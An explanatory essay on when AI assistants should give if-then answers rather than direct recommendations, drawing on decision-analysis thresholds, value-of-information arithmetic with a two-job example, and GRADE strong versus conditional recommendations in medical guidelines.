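# When AI Assistants Should Give If-Then Answers Instead of Direct Recommendations

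## What an if-then answer is

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. People use assistants to write, program, look things up and get advice on what to do. The best choice often depends on what the person cares about, which the assistant may not know. The assistant can give a direct recommendation, which names one option anyway, or an if-then answer, which names a different option for each of two or more stated conditions.

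Suppose a user has two job offers and asks which one to accept. Job A pays $120,000 a year for 60 hours a week, and Job B pays $95,000 for 40. Both require 48 weeks of work a year, and the user gives no other information. This is a value-sensitive choice, meaning that different reasonable values favour different options. Someone saving for a house could sensibly take A, while someone with small children could sensibly take B. An assistant could answer in at least seven ways.

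| Form | A reply of that form | What it tells the user | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recommendation | "Take job B." | Which job to take | Whether to trust the advice |
| If-then answer | "If an extra free hour is worth more than about $26 to you, take job B. If it is worth less, take job A." | Which job goes with which preference | Working out which preference is theirs |
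| Recommendation with a stated exception | "Take job B, unless you need the extra $25,000 to clear a debt." | Which job to take, and what would change that | Checking whether the exception applies |
| Balanced survey | "Job A pays $25,000 more. Job B gives you 20 more free hours a week." | The considerations on each side | All of the weighing |
| Deferral | "Only you can make this decision." | Nothing about the jobs | The whole decision |
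| Hedge | "Job B might be the better choice, though it's hard to say." | A leaning, and some doubt about it | Guessing what the doubt is about |
| Clarifying question | "How much would someone have to pay you to give up a free hour?" | What the choice turns on | Answering, then waiting for the advice |

The $26 is the $25,000 gap in pay divided by the 960 extra hours a year that job A demands.

A balanced survey and an if-then answer can contain the same facts about pay and hours, but the if-then answer also links a preference to a job. A survey can also slip into an unsupported verdict, because calling two options equally good is itself a claim, as Venugopal (2026) points out in a short conceptual paper, *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*. The hedge sounds about as uncertain as the recommendation with a stated exception, but it gives the user nothing to check.

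Research on human advisers has mostly looked at direct recommendations. *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) added three other types: a recommendation against an option, information about the options, and a recommendation about how to decide. In its two studies, people often preferred information about the options. An if-then answer combines that information with some guidance on how to decide, so the finding is mildly encouraging, but the studies did not test if-then answers themselves.

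Medicine has a similar distinction, but its vocabulary is confusing. Guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the strength of their recommendations. *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) explains that a strong recommendation means most informed patients would choose the same treatment, while a weak one means that patients' choices will vary with their values. Newer guidelines often call the weak kind "conditional". In the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on failing lung transplants, such recommendations are worded "we suggest", and clinicians should acknowledge that different choices may suit different patients. A conditional recommendation in this sense still names a single option, and it need not specify which patients should choose otherwise, as an if-then answer must.

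### Where an assistant's habits of answering come from

Which form a user gets depends a good deal on the model behind the assistant. This is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. One way developers train it further is to have people rate or compare its replies, then adjust it to produce more replies like the ones people preferred. Venugopal cites a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues as evidence that this can make models more helpful and bring their replies closer to what users intend.

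Developers also train models on written rules. A model specification is a published description of how a company's models should behave. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company tried to make Claude flatter people less when they asked about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each of a set of invented situations, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar document, which OpenAI uses to train and test its models.

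Either sort of training leaves a model with habits, which differ from model to model. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of chatbot advice to patients, compared how often various models gave a "clean" recommendation, one without a caution. For medications, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%, and it varied even between models from the same developer.

One line in an assistant's notes about a user can make some models more likely to recommend an option without laying out the trade-off. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. When the notes held only the facts of the case, 0–3% of answers picked an option without laying out the trade-off. When Cahyono added that the user prefers short, simple answers, the share rose to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but stayed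 at 3% for GPT-6 Luna. One Gemini reply told a parent choosing between train and plane to take the train, partly for the carbon footprint, though parents differ widely in how much they care about that. Cahyono's test does not distinguish if-then answers from balanced surveys of the options, so the low starting figures do not show that models give if-then answers by default.

These habits reach many people. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers, and the company gives "whether to take the job" as an example. ChatGPT is larger, with 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026 according to OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, as reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A careers adviser who tells everyone to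 take the money affects only their own clients, but a widely used model with the same habit would push a large number of people the same way.

### Conditions about values and conditions about facts

The "if" part of an if-then answer is a condition, and a condition and the option it leads to form a branch. A value condition is about what the user cares about and how much, such as "if an extra free hour is worth more than $26 to you". A factual condition is about the world or the user's situation, such as "if job A pays overtime on top of the salary".

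Computer scientists have studied the factual kind. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *ConditionalQA*, collected questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions, and found that the systems of the day had particular trouble identifying those conditions. *Chain of Condition* (2024), which uses the same collection, separates questions that already satisfy every necessary condition from questions whose complete answer must include the unsatisfied conditions. The same distinction applies to values. If the user had said that they would gladly pay $50 for a free hour, "take job B" would be a complete answer without an "if".

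Linguists have studied the value kind more closely, because sentences of the form "if you want X, you should do Y" behave oddly. *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals* (Condoravdi and Lauer, 2016) discusses a stranger who looks lost on a New York subway platform. You tell him that if he wants to go to Harlem, he has to take the A train. He is actually going to Hoboken, which is on a different line, but what you said is still true. The "if" clause supposes that he has a certain aim and also uses that aim to rank the trains, so the sentence is true whatever he actually wants. If you had just told him to take the A train, you would have sent him the wrong way. An assistant can therefore state a value branch truthfully without knowing anything about the user's aims.

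Condoravdi and Lauer also ask which other preferences count alongside the stated one. In the example of the two jobs, this question accounts for most of the difficulty. "If you want more money, take job A" is poor advice for someone who wants both more money and evenings with their children, as many people do. A value condition therefore usually has to specify how much the person wants something as well as what they want.

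The wording of an if-clause does not always show whether to treat what someone wants as an aim to serve. Cariani's *Default Premise Semantics* gives two sentences about a person who wants to put sugar in their soup. The first, that the person should use a spoon, takes the want as an aim. The second, that they should see a doctor, takes it as a fact about them, possibly a worrying one. "If you want to work 60 hours a week" could also be read in either way.

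Many conditions mix facts with values. Suppose job B allows remote work and job A does not, and the assistant writes, "If you may need to move within two years, take job B." Whether the user needs to move depends partly on what they value. A user whose mother is ill may need to move because they have decided that caring for her comes before their career, while another user with an equally ill mother may pay for help and stay put. If the assistant treated the move as a plain fact and estimated its probability from how often people of that age relocate, it would be forecasting a decision the user has not yet made.

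### When to give a probability and when to give a condition

Suppose the company offering job A might cut the post within a year, and neither the user nor the assistant can find out in advance. "If the company keeps the post, take job A" may be true, but the user has to choose before learning whether it will. An estimate of the risk, say one in five, would help because the user can weigh it against the higher salary.

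Uncertainty about the user's values differs from uncertainty about facts because the user can usually resolve it. Suppose an assistant knew that 70% of people with these two offers would be better off in job B. "Take job B" would be the best single guess, but it would be wrong for three users in ten, most of whom could have corrected it with one sentence about themselves. Nothing the user could say would remove the risk of losing the post. The assistant should therefore give a probability for that risk, but use a condition or ask a question when the answer depends on what the user values.

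*What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a paper on ambiguous factual questions, includes a similar rule in one of its comparison prompts. The model should clarify when the user can resolve the problem, and abstain when the question is clear but the model does not know the answer. This rule depends on who can find the missing information, which does not perfectly separate facts from values. Users know whether they have debts, so debt is a good factual condition, but some people don't know how much they value a free hour until somebody asks.

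Venugopal puts the matter in logical terms, with a scholarship as the example. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need; student B has 8.7 and severe need. Call these facts *F*. On a strict definition, an answer *y* is correct only if *F* entails it, and *F* entails neither student. Add a criterion θ, such as "merit comes first", and one of them does follow:

*F* ∪ {θ} ⊨ *y*

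A bare direct recommendation leaves its assumption unstated, whereas an if-then answer states one at the start of each branch. Venugopal conjectures that when the facts leave the answer open, no reply can be strictly correct, free of unsupported preference and decisive at once. This follows almost immediately from such strict definitions, so the framework is more useful for describing the problem than as a new finding about it.

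Venugopal also proposes that the assistant ask when the user has supplied no criterion, give conditional answers when several criteria are plausible, and recommend with stated assumptions when an answer must include a decision to be useful. The two-job question fits all three descriptions, so this policy does not determine which response to give. The number of unknowns is probably a better guide. Reading two short branches takes the user less effort than another round of conversation, but if the answer depends on six things about the user, a question is easier.

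In practice, assistants often do neither. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, studied 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs. In the largest set of logs, about one request in six was long but contained little information. Models tended to answer these more briefly and vaguely, without asking a clarifying question. They did ask questions in response to another style of request that had just as little detail. The logs don't show what users preferred, so the study can't measure how many of them got the wrong advice.

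### What makes an if-then answer useful

An if-then answer must meet three requirements to be useful.

Every branch must name an option. "If you mainly want money, take job A; if you want a balance, think about which job offers one" fails because its second half leaves the user to choose the job. Venugopal's model answer to the scholarship question makes the same mistake. It picks student A if merit comes first and student B if need does, but if both matter, the user is told to specify a weight. Both will matter to most scholarship committees, so the answer names no student in the most common case.

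The user must also be able to tell which condition holds. "If you value work-life balance, take job B; if you are ambitious, take job A" gives a job for each condition, but many people would say yes to both. "If job A would make you happier, take job A" is worse, because it more or less repeats the user's question. A threshold, the strength of a preference at which the best option changes, is easier to apply. Users can compare $26 an hour with something familiar, such as overtime they have turned down or what they would pay a cleaner, though some will still find this hard.

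Finally, the branches should cover the likely cases. "If you plan to retire at 45, take job A; if you have a baby on the way, take job B" is clear, but it doesn't help most users, who are in neither position. The branches don't have to cover every case, and one for a rare case, such as a user about to inherit a fortune, would only make the answer longer. The $26 version covers nearly everyone if the two jobs differ only in pay and hours. It doesn't cover a user who would hate the work at job B or whose visa depends on job A, and adding a branch for them may be worth the extra length.

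## How decision analysts find where values change the answer

The $26 threshold in the two-job example comes from decision analysis, a set of methods for breaking a hard choice into parts that people can work out separately. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named the field in 1966, and Howard Raiffa of Harvard published its first textbook in 1968. They wanted to help people make choices that fit their own beliefs and preferences, which is roughly what a user wants from an assistant. Their methods also help decide when an if-then answer is worth the trouble and when the assistant should just name an option.

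### Keeping probabilities apart from preferences

Howard divided a decision into options, information about where each might lead, and preferences among those results. To combine them, the analyst lists each option's possible results and gives each result a probability and, separately, a utility, which is a number for how much the person would like it. The analyst then multiplies each result's utility by its probability and adds the products to get the option's expected utility. The best option has the highest expected utility.

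The probabilities and the utilities in a decision often come from different people. A surgeon may know that a knee operation fails one time in ten, but only the patient knows how bad it would be to give up hiking. If the surgeon just says "I wouldn't operate", the patient can't tell how much of that advice reflects the surgeon's estimate and how much reflects the surgeon's preferences. If the surgeon gives the estimate separately, the patient can combine it with their own preferences instead.

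Ralph Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), extended the method to choices with several aims, where the person has to say how much of one thing they would give up for more of another. The simplest case is a fixed rate of exchange. Let *v* be what an extra free hour is worth to the user, in dollars. Then

advantage of job B over job A = 960*v* − 25,000 dollars a year

The assistant can get the 960 and the 25,000 from the job offers, but *v* has to come from the user. The advantage is zero when *v* = 25,000 / 960, which is the $26 threshold.

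### Dominance and sensitivity analysis

Before asking about anyone's values, an analyst checks whether they matter. Suppose a third offer, job C, pays $90,000 for 45 hours a week. Job B pays more for less work, so if the jobs are otherwise alike, nobody who wants money and free time should take C. Analysts say that B dominates C, meaning that B is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The assistant can rule out C without adding a condition.

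Some options are never the best choice even though no single alternative dominates them. A job D that paid $100,000 for 50 hours would beat B on pay and A on hours. But D is better than A only for someone who values a free hour at more than about $42, and better than B only for someone who values it at less than about $10. Nobody is in both groups, so D needs no branch. If D paid $112,000 instead, it would be the best job for anyone who values a free hour at between about $17 and $35, and a good if-then answer would have three branches.

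Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see whether the best option changes. At $20 an hour, job A is ahead by $5,800 a year, and at $30, job B is ahead by $3,800. Many people probably have values on each side of the threshold between those rates, so this choice is sensitive to *v*. If the gap in pay were only $2,000, the threshold would be about $2 an hour, and the assistant could recommend job B to almost everyone.

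The same test works on the facts, and the $26 threshold is sensitive to both tax and hours. It uses pay before tax. A user who keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar would gain only $17,500 from job A, which lowers the threshold to about $18. People pay cleaners out of taxed income, so someone who would pay a cleaner up to $22 to free up an hour should take job B, even though the $26 threshold points to job A. If job A takes 55 hours a week, the threshold before tax rises to about $35. An assistant that gives a threshold should therefore say whether it means money before or after tax. Otherwise a user may choose the wrong job because of an arithmetic error that looks like a difference in values.

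### The treatment threshold in medicine

Medicine took up thresholds early. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Pauker and Kassirer wanted to know how likely a disease must be before treating the patient is better than not treating. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their equations. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *U*₁ be the utility of treating someone who has it, *U*₂ of treating someone who doesn't, *U*₃ of not treating someone who has it, and *U*₄ of not treating someone who doesn't. Then

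expected utility of treating = *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂

expected utility of not treating = *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄

The benefit of treating a sick patient is *b* = *U*₁ − *U*₃, and the harm of treating a healthy one is *h* = *U*₄ − *U*₂. Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for *p* gives the treatment threshold:

*p*ₜ = *h* / (*b* + *h*) = 1 / (1 + *b*/*h*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the disease is more than 10% likely. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very likely. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain the patient has cancer before giving it.

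*Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision to act or not. Values affect the threshold through *b*/*h*, the ratio of benefits to harms. According to *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, analysts typically take the benefits and harms from the best published evidence. This is convenient, but it gives every patient the same threshold, even those who would mind the side effects far more than the average person.

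The formula also works in the other direction. If the doctor knows *p*, treatment is better whenever *b*/*h* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 4 for a disease that is 20% likely. The doctor could then say, "If leaving this disease untreated would be more than four times as bad for you as having the treatment when you don't need it, treatment is the better choice." This turns the doctor's probability estimate into a condition about values, and the patient decides whether it holds. It is unclear whether many patients could judge "four times as bad".

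### When an if-then answer beats a direct recommendation

If every plausible value favours the same option, the assistant should recommend it. An if-then answer would only add a branch that nobody needs.

If plausible values favour different options, the assistant has to compare what users gain by sorting themselves with what the sorting costs them. The gain is what decision analysts call the value of information, meaning how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Write *u*(*a*, *θ*) for how good option *a* is for a user with values *θ*. Then

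value of information = E[maxₐ *u*(*a*, *θ*)] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *θ*)]

where E stands for the average over the users who might be asking. In the first term each user takes the option that is best for them. In the second, everyone takes the same option, the one with the best average. The difference is never negative, because people who all choose correctly for themselves can't do worse on average than people who all get the same job. Any case against an if-then answer on these terms has to rest on the effort of reading it and on the mistakes people make in using it. So the rule is to give an if-then answer when

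value of information > cost of reading and thinking + expected loss from wrong branches

Suppose the assistant thinks that a free hour is worth $40 to the user with probability 0.7 and $15 with probability 0.3. For a $40 user, job B is better than job A by 960 × 40 − 25,000 = $13,400 a year. For a $15 user, it is worse by $10,600. If the assistant recommends job B to everyone, the average gain relative to job A is

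0.7 × 13,400 − 0.3 × 10,600 = $6,200

If it gives an if-then answer and everyone picks the right branch, the $40 users gain $13,400 and the $15 users stay with job A, which counts as zero. The average is 0.7 × 13,400 = $9,380. The value of information is the difference, $3,180 a year.

Now let a fraction *e* of each group pick the wrong branch. Some $40 users miss out on job B, some $15 users land in it, and the average falls to

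9,380 − 12,560*e*

This equals $6,200 when *e* is about 0.25. So if more than about a quarter of users pick the wrong branch, the assistant would do better to tell everyone to take job B.

The probabilities in this example are invented, so it is worth changing them:

| Chance that a free hour is worth $40 to the user | Better single recommendation | Average gain from it | Average gain if everyone picks the right branch | Error rate that wipes out the advantage |
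|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Job A | $0 | $2,680 | 24% |
| 50% | Job B | $1,400 | $6,700 | 44% |
| 70% | Job B | $6,200 | $9,380 | 25% |
| 90% | Job B | $11,000 | $12,060 | 8% |
| 95% | Job B | $12,200 | $12,730 | 4% |

The better single recommendation switches from job A to job B at 44%, the threshold that Pauker and Kassirer's formula gives for a benefit of $13,400 and a harm of $10,600. Near that point the assistant is almost guessing, and an if-then answer helps even if users make mistakes applying it. At 95%, an if-then answer would improve on "take job B" only if users applied it very carefully. An assistant that already knows a lot about a user should therefore give fewer if-then answers than one that knows little.

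The effort of working through an if-then answer matters little in a choice between jobs but a great deal in small decisions. For a user who values their time at $40 an hour, five minutes' thought about the jobs costs a little over $3, against an expected gain of $3,180. Suppose the same user asks which of two cafés to go to, the better one is worth $3 more to them, and the assistant's best guess is wrong 30% of the time. An if-then answer that always led them to the better café would then be worth 90 cents more, on average, than the assistant's guess. Two minutes of thinking about what they want from a café would cost them $1.33, so the assistant should just pick one.

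### What the calculation assumes

The break-even rate of 25% is probably too low for real users. The example has only two types of user, both far from the threshold, so every mistake costs more than $10,000. Real users' values are more spread out, and those most likely to pick the wrong branch are presumably near the threshold, where the two jobs are almost equally good. Someone who values a free hour at $28 and wrongly takes job A loses only $1,880. But direct recommendations also do better in practice than in the calculation above, because some of the $15 users would ignore the advice to take job B. Experiments are needed to measure how often people pick the wrong branch, and research on patient decision aids provides some of the evidence.

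A more serious assumption is that the user can put a price on free time, and that the price is the same for every hour. For most people the first hours off are worth more than the later ones. Suppose a user would pay $40 an hour for the first 480 hours and $15 for the rest. All 960 hours are then worth $26,400, an average of $27.50 an hour. That average is the number to compare with $26, and job B wins narrowly. A user who is asked about "an extra free hour" may well think of the first one and answer $40, which makes job B look far better than it is. Someone who needs at least $100,000 and can't work more than 50 hours has no fixed price for time, and the only job that suits them is job D, which paid $100,000 for 50 hours.

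Other people won't put a price on time with their children. The assistant can avoid the hourly rate by asking whether they would give up 20 free hours a week for about $520. This is easier to picture, but it nearly repeats the original question, and the answer is harder to compare with other choices, which is what made the hourly rate useful. If the user can't answer either version, there is no threshold to find, and a balanced survey may be the most the assistant can honestly offer.

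The averages also weight a dollar equally for every user, and the sum leaves out any value people may place on making up their own minds. An analyst could account for both, but would have to guess more numbers.

### When to ask first

A clarifying question adds another round of conversation, but the assistant may then pick the right branch for users more often than they would themselves. It can ask about things they know, such as overtime they have turned down, and do the arithmetic for them. Suppose that 20% of users would pick the wrong branch of an if-then answer, and that a question would cut this to 10%. With the 70% and 30% probabilities, the direct recommendation yields $6,200, the if-then answer $6,868 and the question $8,124. The question is the best of the three as long as the extra wait costs the user less than $1,256, as it nearly always will when the user is choosing a job.

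A user who is asked a question may never reply. Suppose those who drop out choose a job by tossing a coin, for an average gain of $3,100. Asking the question then does better than giving the if-then answer as long as fewer than a quarter of users drop out. People deciding about a job will probably tolerate one question, but not ten.

Asking questions works even better when several facts about the user matter, because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. The assistant can start with the question that rules out the most combinations. For example, if the user's visa depends on job A, the other five conditions may not matter.

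Researchers have begun to build this reasoning into assistants. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a program that calculates the expected gain from each question it could ask, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and asks the one with the highest net value if that value is positive. To calculate the gain, it uses a language model to estimate how users with different aims would reply. The paper argues that simple rules for when to ask often fail because they ignore the stakes. As with any such calculation, a poor guess about what users want gives a poor estimate of a question's value. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) applies the same idea to assistants that carry out long tasks, where questions interrupt and delay the work and their value should depend on when they are asked. For example, a question about free time is less useful once the assistant has drafted a letter accepting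 job A.

Sometimes an assistant should answer first and let the user object. One prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tells the model that the user will correct an off-topic answer, so the model can commit to an answer sooner. This suits factual questions, where people can usually see that they got the wrong answer. But someone who hears "take job B" may not notice that the advice assumes a free hour is worth more than $26.

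A recommendation with a stated exception deals with that problem, and in this example it does surprisingly well. Suppose 40% of users have no idea what a free hour is worth to them, and the rest know exactly. Given two equal branches, the 40% guess, and half of them guess wrong. That is the 20% error rate from before, and the average gain is $6,868. Now suppose the assistant says, "Take job B, unless an extra free hour is worth less than $26 to you." The users who don't know will mostly fall back on job B, which is the better bet for them. If all of them do, the average gain is

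0.4 × 6,200 + 0.6 × 9,380 = $8,108

This is only $16 less than the clarifying question yields, and nobody has to wait. The benefit comes from having a good default. If the two kinds of user were equally common, defaulting to job B would beat a coin toss by only $700 a year for each undecided user, compared with $3,100 here. The assistant should name a default when it has good reason to think that one option suits most people in the user's position. Otherwise, it should present the branches as equals.

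### Strong and conditional recommendations in medical guidelines

Panels that write medical guidelines have the same problem on a larger scale, since they advise patients they can't question. Many use a rating system called GRADE, in which a recommendation is either strong or conditional, and either for or against an option. More than 120 organisations have endorsed the system or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*

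The panel chooses between the two labels by judging whether differences in people's values would change the answer, which amounts to a sensitivity analysis. If hardly anyone's values would change it, the recommendation is strong. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues explain in *GRADE guidelines* (2013) that even a weak, or conditional, recommendation should name the option most informed people would choose.

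*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) gives a recent version of the criteria. The panel takes an individual patient's point of view and weighs the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most for whole populations. The panel starts by looking at evidence on what patients value and deciding how small a difference in each outcome patients would still care about. In general, it should make a strong recommendation only if the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. It should write down the values behind each recommendation.

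Many panels work through these criteria on a form. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reproduces the questions in *Evidence to decision and making recommendations*. The question on values is whether people differ in how much they value the main outcomes. The example given is a treatment that makes life slightly longer but somewhat worse, which some people would accept and others would not. Panels can also make different recommendations for different groups. Australia's alcohol guidelines have separate advice for the general population, pregnant women and young people, which is an if-then answer with factual conditions.

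GRADE's own use of the word "threshold" has recently become more prominent. Cochrane (2025), a network that reviews medical evidence, reports that the GRADE working group has launched the GRADE Book as its official source, with major changes to the method based on "decision thresholds". *GRADE Guidance* (2025) explains that panels use these thresholds as benchmarks for the size of a treatment's benefits and harms. Because they refer to effect sizes, they don't show how strong a patient's preference must be before another treatment becomes the better choice.

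The labels also affect what clinicians and health authorities should do. Andrews and colleagues write that when a recommendation is strong, clinicians can spend less time on the decision and more on helping the patient carry it out. When it is weak, they should take time to find out what the patient values, perhaps with a formal decision aid. Health authorities can turn a strong recommendation into policy and judge hospitals by whether they follow it. They should not judge hospitals by how many patients follow a weak one, though they may check whether patients got the information and help they needed to decide.

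*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel's strong recommendation against giving thyroid hormones to patients with subclinical hypothyroidism, a mild thyroid disorder. Patients had much the same quality of life and symptoms with or without the hormones, and some low-quality evidence suggested that they could do harm. This is close to dominance, because it is hard to think of values that would favour taking a drug that does not make patients feel better and may harm them.

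As an example of a conditional recommendation, Andrews and colleagues quote UpToDate, an online medical reference for doctors, on achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. For most healthy patients having an invasive procedure, UpToDate suggested surgery to cut the muscle rather than stretching it with a balloon. It added that patients could reasonably choose the balloon if they wanted to avoid surgery and the acid reflux that often follows it, and would accept a higher chance that the treatment fails or the problem returns. This exception is a good one because it names both the patient's values and the option that fits them, but it gives no threshold for how much the patient must dislike reflux.

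A recommendation may be labeled "conditional" because the evidence is poor, or because the evidence is good but patients want different things. The *GRADE Handbook* of Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), which the GRADE Book is replacing, gives an example of the second situation. In one type of advanced lung cancer, high-quality evidence shows that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months on average but causes more side effects. A panel may still make only a weak, or conditional, recommendation because patients will disagree about whether those months are worth it. The panel's separate rating of the evidence helps readers tell the two situations apart, since a conditional recommendation based on high-quality evidence usually reflects a difference in values. When the evidence is poor, though, readers can't tell from the two ratings whether values matter as well.

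Andrews and colleagues describe two panels in the same guideline project that recommended different drugs because they made different assumptions about values. Both relied on one trial that compared aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug, in people with diseased arteries. The stroke panel put a high value on a small reduction in strokes and recommended clopidogrel. The panel for disease in the limbs put a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits and recommended aspirin. Each panel gave a direct recommendation and stated its assumption, so a reader who found both could combine them into an if-then answer.

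Sometimes even a conditional recommendation goes too far. Adults with thalassemia major, an inherited blood disease, may have to choose between a transplant that could cure them but carries about a 33% risk of early death, and a lifetime of transfusions with an uncertain outlook. Andrews and colleagues accept that the only sensible advice here may be for doctor and patient to talk about what the patient wants. They treat such cases as rare and say panels should not withhold a recommendation merely because patients will choose differently, since weak recommendations are meant for that situation. They also cite clinicians who complained of frustration when a US task force gave them no guidance. Giving no guidance is harder to justify for an AI assistant than for a printed guideline, because the assistant can talk to the patient.

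### How panels misuse the labels

Panels call recommendations strong far more often than their own rules allow. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined 456 recommendations in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of these, 289 were strong, and more than half of those were based on evidence the panels had rated low or very low.

GRADE accepts strong recommendations based on low or very low confidence in the evidence in five kinds of exception, such as a life-threatening illness where a treatment might help, or a treatment with uncertain benefits and certain harms. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* (2025), a help page for software that panels use, describes these as cases in which the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The thyroid recommendation falls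 under one of these exceptions.

In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues reviewed the 160 strong recommendations that rested on weak evidence. They found that only 25 fitted an accepted exception and that 73 (46%) should have been conditional. Most of the others either had better evidence than the panel had recorded or were statements of good practice that needed no grade.

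*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in Irish national guidelines rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies at all. But half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce and waiting is dangerous. Of the 96 recommendations, just over 70% of those with some evidence behind them fitted an accepted exception to the rule against making strong recommendations on weak evidence. None of the guidelines mentioned this, so a doctor reading one could not have told whether a strong recommendation was a justified exception or the panel was overconfident.

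American heart and cancer societies, which use their own grading systems, also make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence. Yao and colleagues found that, among such recommendations in the heart guidelines, 58% of those that panels described as expert consensus were strong, compared with 38% of those described as evidence-based. Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations, 113 were for doing something rather than against it. If the overconfidence ran equally in both directions, it would be less worrying, because at least some of the errors would cancel out.

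Following GRADE properly may help. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged that 96% of 504 strong recommendations based on weak evidence in traditional Chinese medicine guidelines were inappropriate, compared with 12.5% of 104 in guidelines that used GRADE. The two sets of guidelines differ in much besides the rating system, so the whole gap can't be attributed to GRADE.

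Interviews with WHO panel members suggest why this happens. *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* reports that some members doubted conditional recommendations were worth making, and some feared that people would ignore them. Politics also played a part, as did members' conviction that a treatment worked, however the evidence was rated. The fear that conditional recommendations will be ignored has some basis, since Chong and colleagues cite research showing that countries adopt strong WHO recommendations more often than conditional ones. But if a panel labels every recommendation strong so that people will follow it, readers lose their only sign that values matter.

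### How clinicians read the labels

Clinicians often misread a conditional recommendation as a poor one. *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* reports interviews with people who treat children with cancer. Most understood "strong" correctly, but some took "weak" to mean "a failure" or "no better than a random recommendation", and participants said they would be less likely to follow weak recommendations. This reading is mistaken, because a weak, or conditional, recommendation still favors the choice that most informed people would make.

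Changing the wording has not solved the problem. Andrews and colleagues describe a randomised trial of three pairs of phrases, including "we recommend" with "we suggest", and "clinicians should" with "clinicians might". No pair was clearly better at conveying how strong a recommendation was. The cancer researchers tried adding a sentence explaining that a weak recommendation suits most patients but may depend on circumstances or values, but it didn't help. They also tried filled and faded circles, which most participants mistook for bullet points or found confusing.

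The added sentence stated that values might matter, but not which values or what a patient who held them should do instead. The achalasia advice includes both. Nobody in these studies compared that kind of wording with a label alone, so the wording may also fail, but it at least gives the doctor something to ask the patient about.

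## Whether the choice is the user's to make

Expected utility treats a direct recommendation as a bet that pays off for most users and fails for some. Many people dislike such recommendations for a different reason. They think an assistant has no business weighing someone's salary against their evenings, even if it would usually get the answer right. Their argument appeals to autonomy, a person's right to run their own life, and has four premises:

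1. Which option is best for the user depends on values.
2. The values that count are the user's own.
3. The assistant does not know what they are.
4. A direct recommendation puts the assistant's values in their place.

If all four are true, the assistant shouldn't just name an option. It could ask about the user's values or, if it has to answer at once, give an if-then answer.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made an early version of this argument about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments for doctors by how long patients were likely to survive free of disease. The ranking did not account for some patients' willingness to give up months of life to avoid nausea or long hospital stays. A doctor could still ask about this afterwards, but McDougall argued that patients' values should shape the ranking itself, not just their reaction to a list with its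 top options in green. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" software, which would rank treatments differently for patients with different priorities.

### Testing the premises

The choice between the two jobs depends on the user's values, but many choices don't. When one option dominates another, as job B dominates job C, the autonomy argument is no reason for the assistant to withhold a recommendation.

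When a user is choosing a job, mostly their own values count, because they will be working the hours. But values can differ from what the user wants today. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses "values" only for principles that guide a person across many situations. Someone who has just opened a large bill may want the job with the bigger salary that day and regret taking it months later. An if-then answer doesn't separate passing wishes from lasting values, and some users don't know what they value.

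It is often untrue that the assistant doesn't know the user's values, because people who ask for advice usually explain themselves. Suppose the user mentions that they haven't had dinner with their children since March. Suppose also that people who value a free hour at $40 are four times as likely to say this as people who value it at $15. If the assistant began with probabilities of 70% and 30% for the two groups, the remark raises the first to about 90%:

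0.7 × 4 / (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.90

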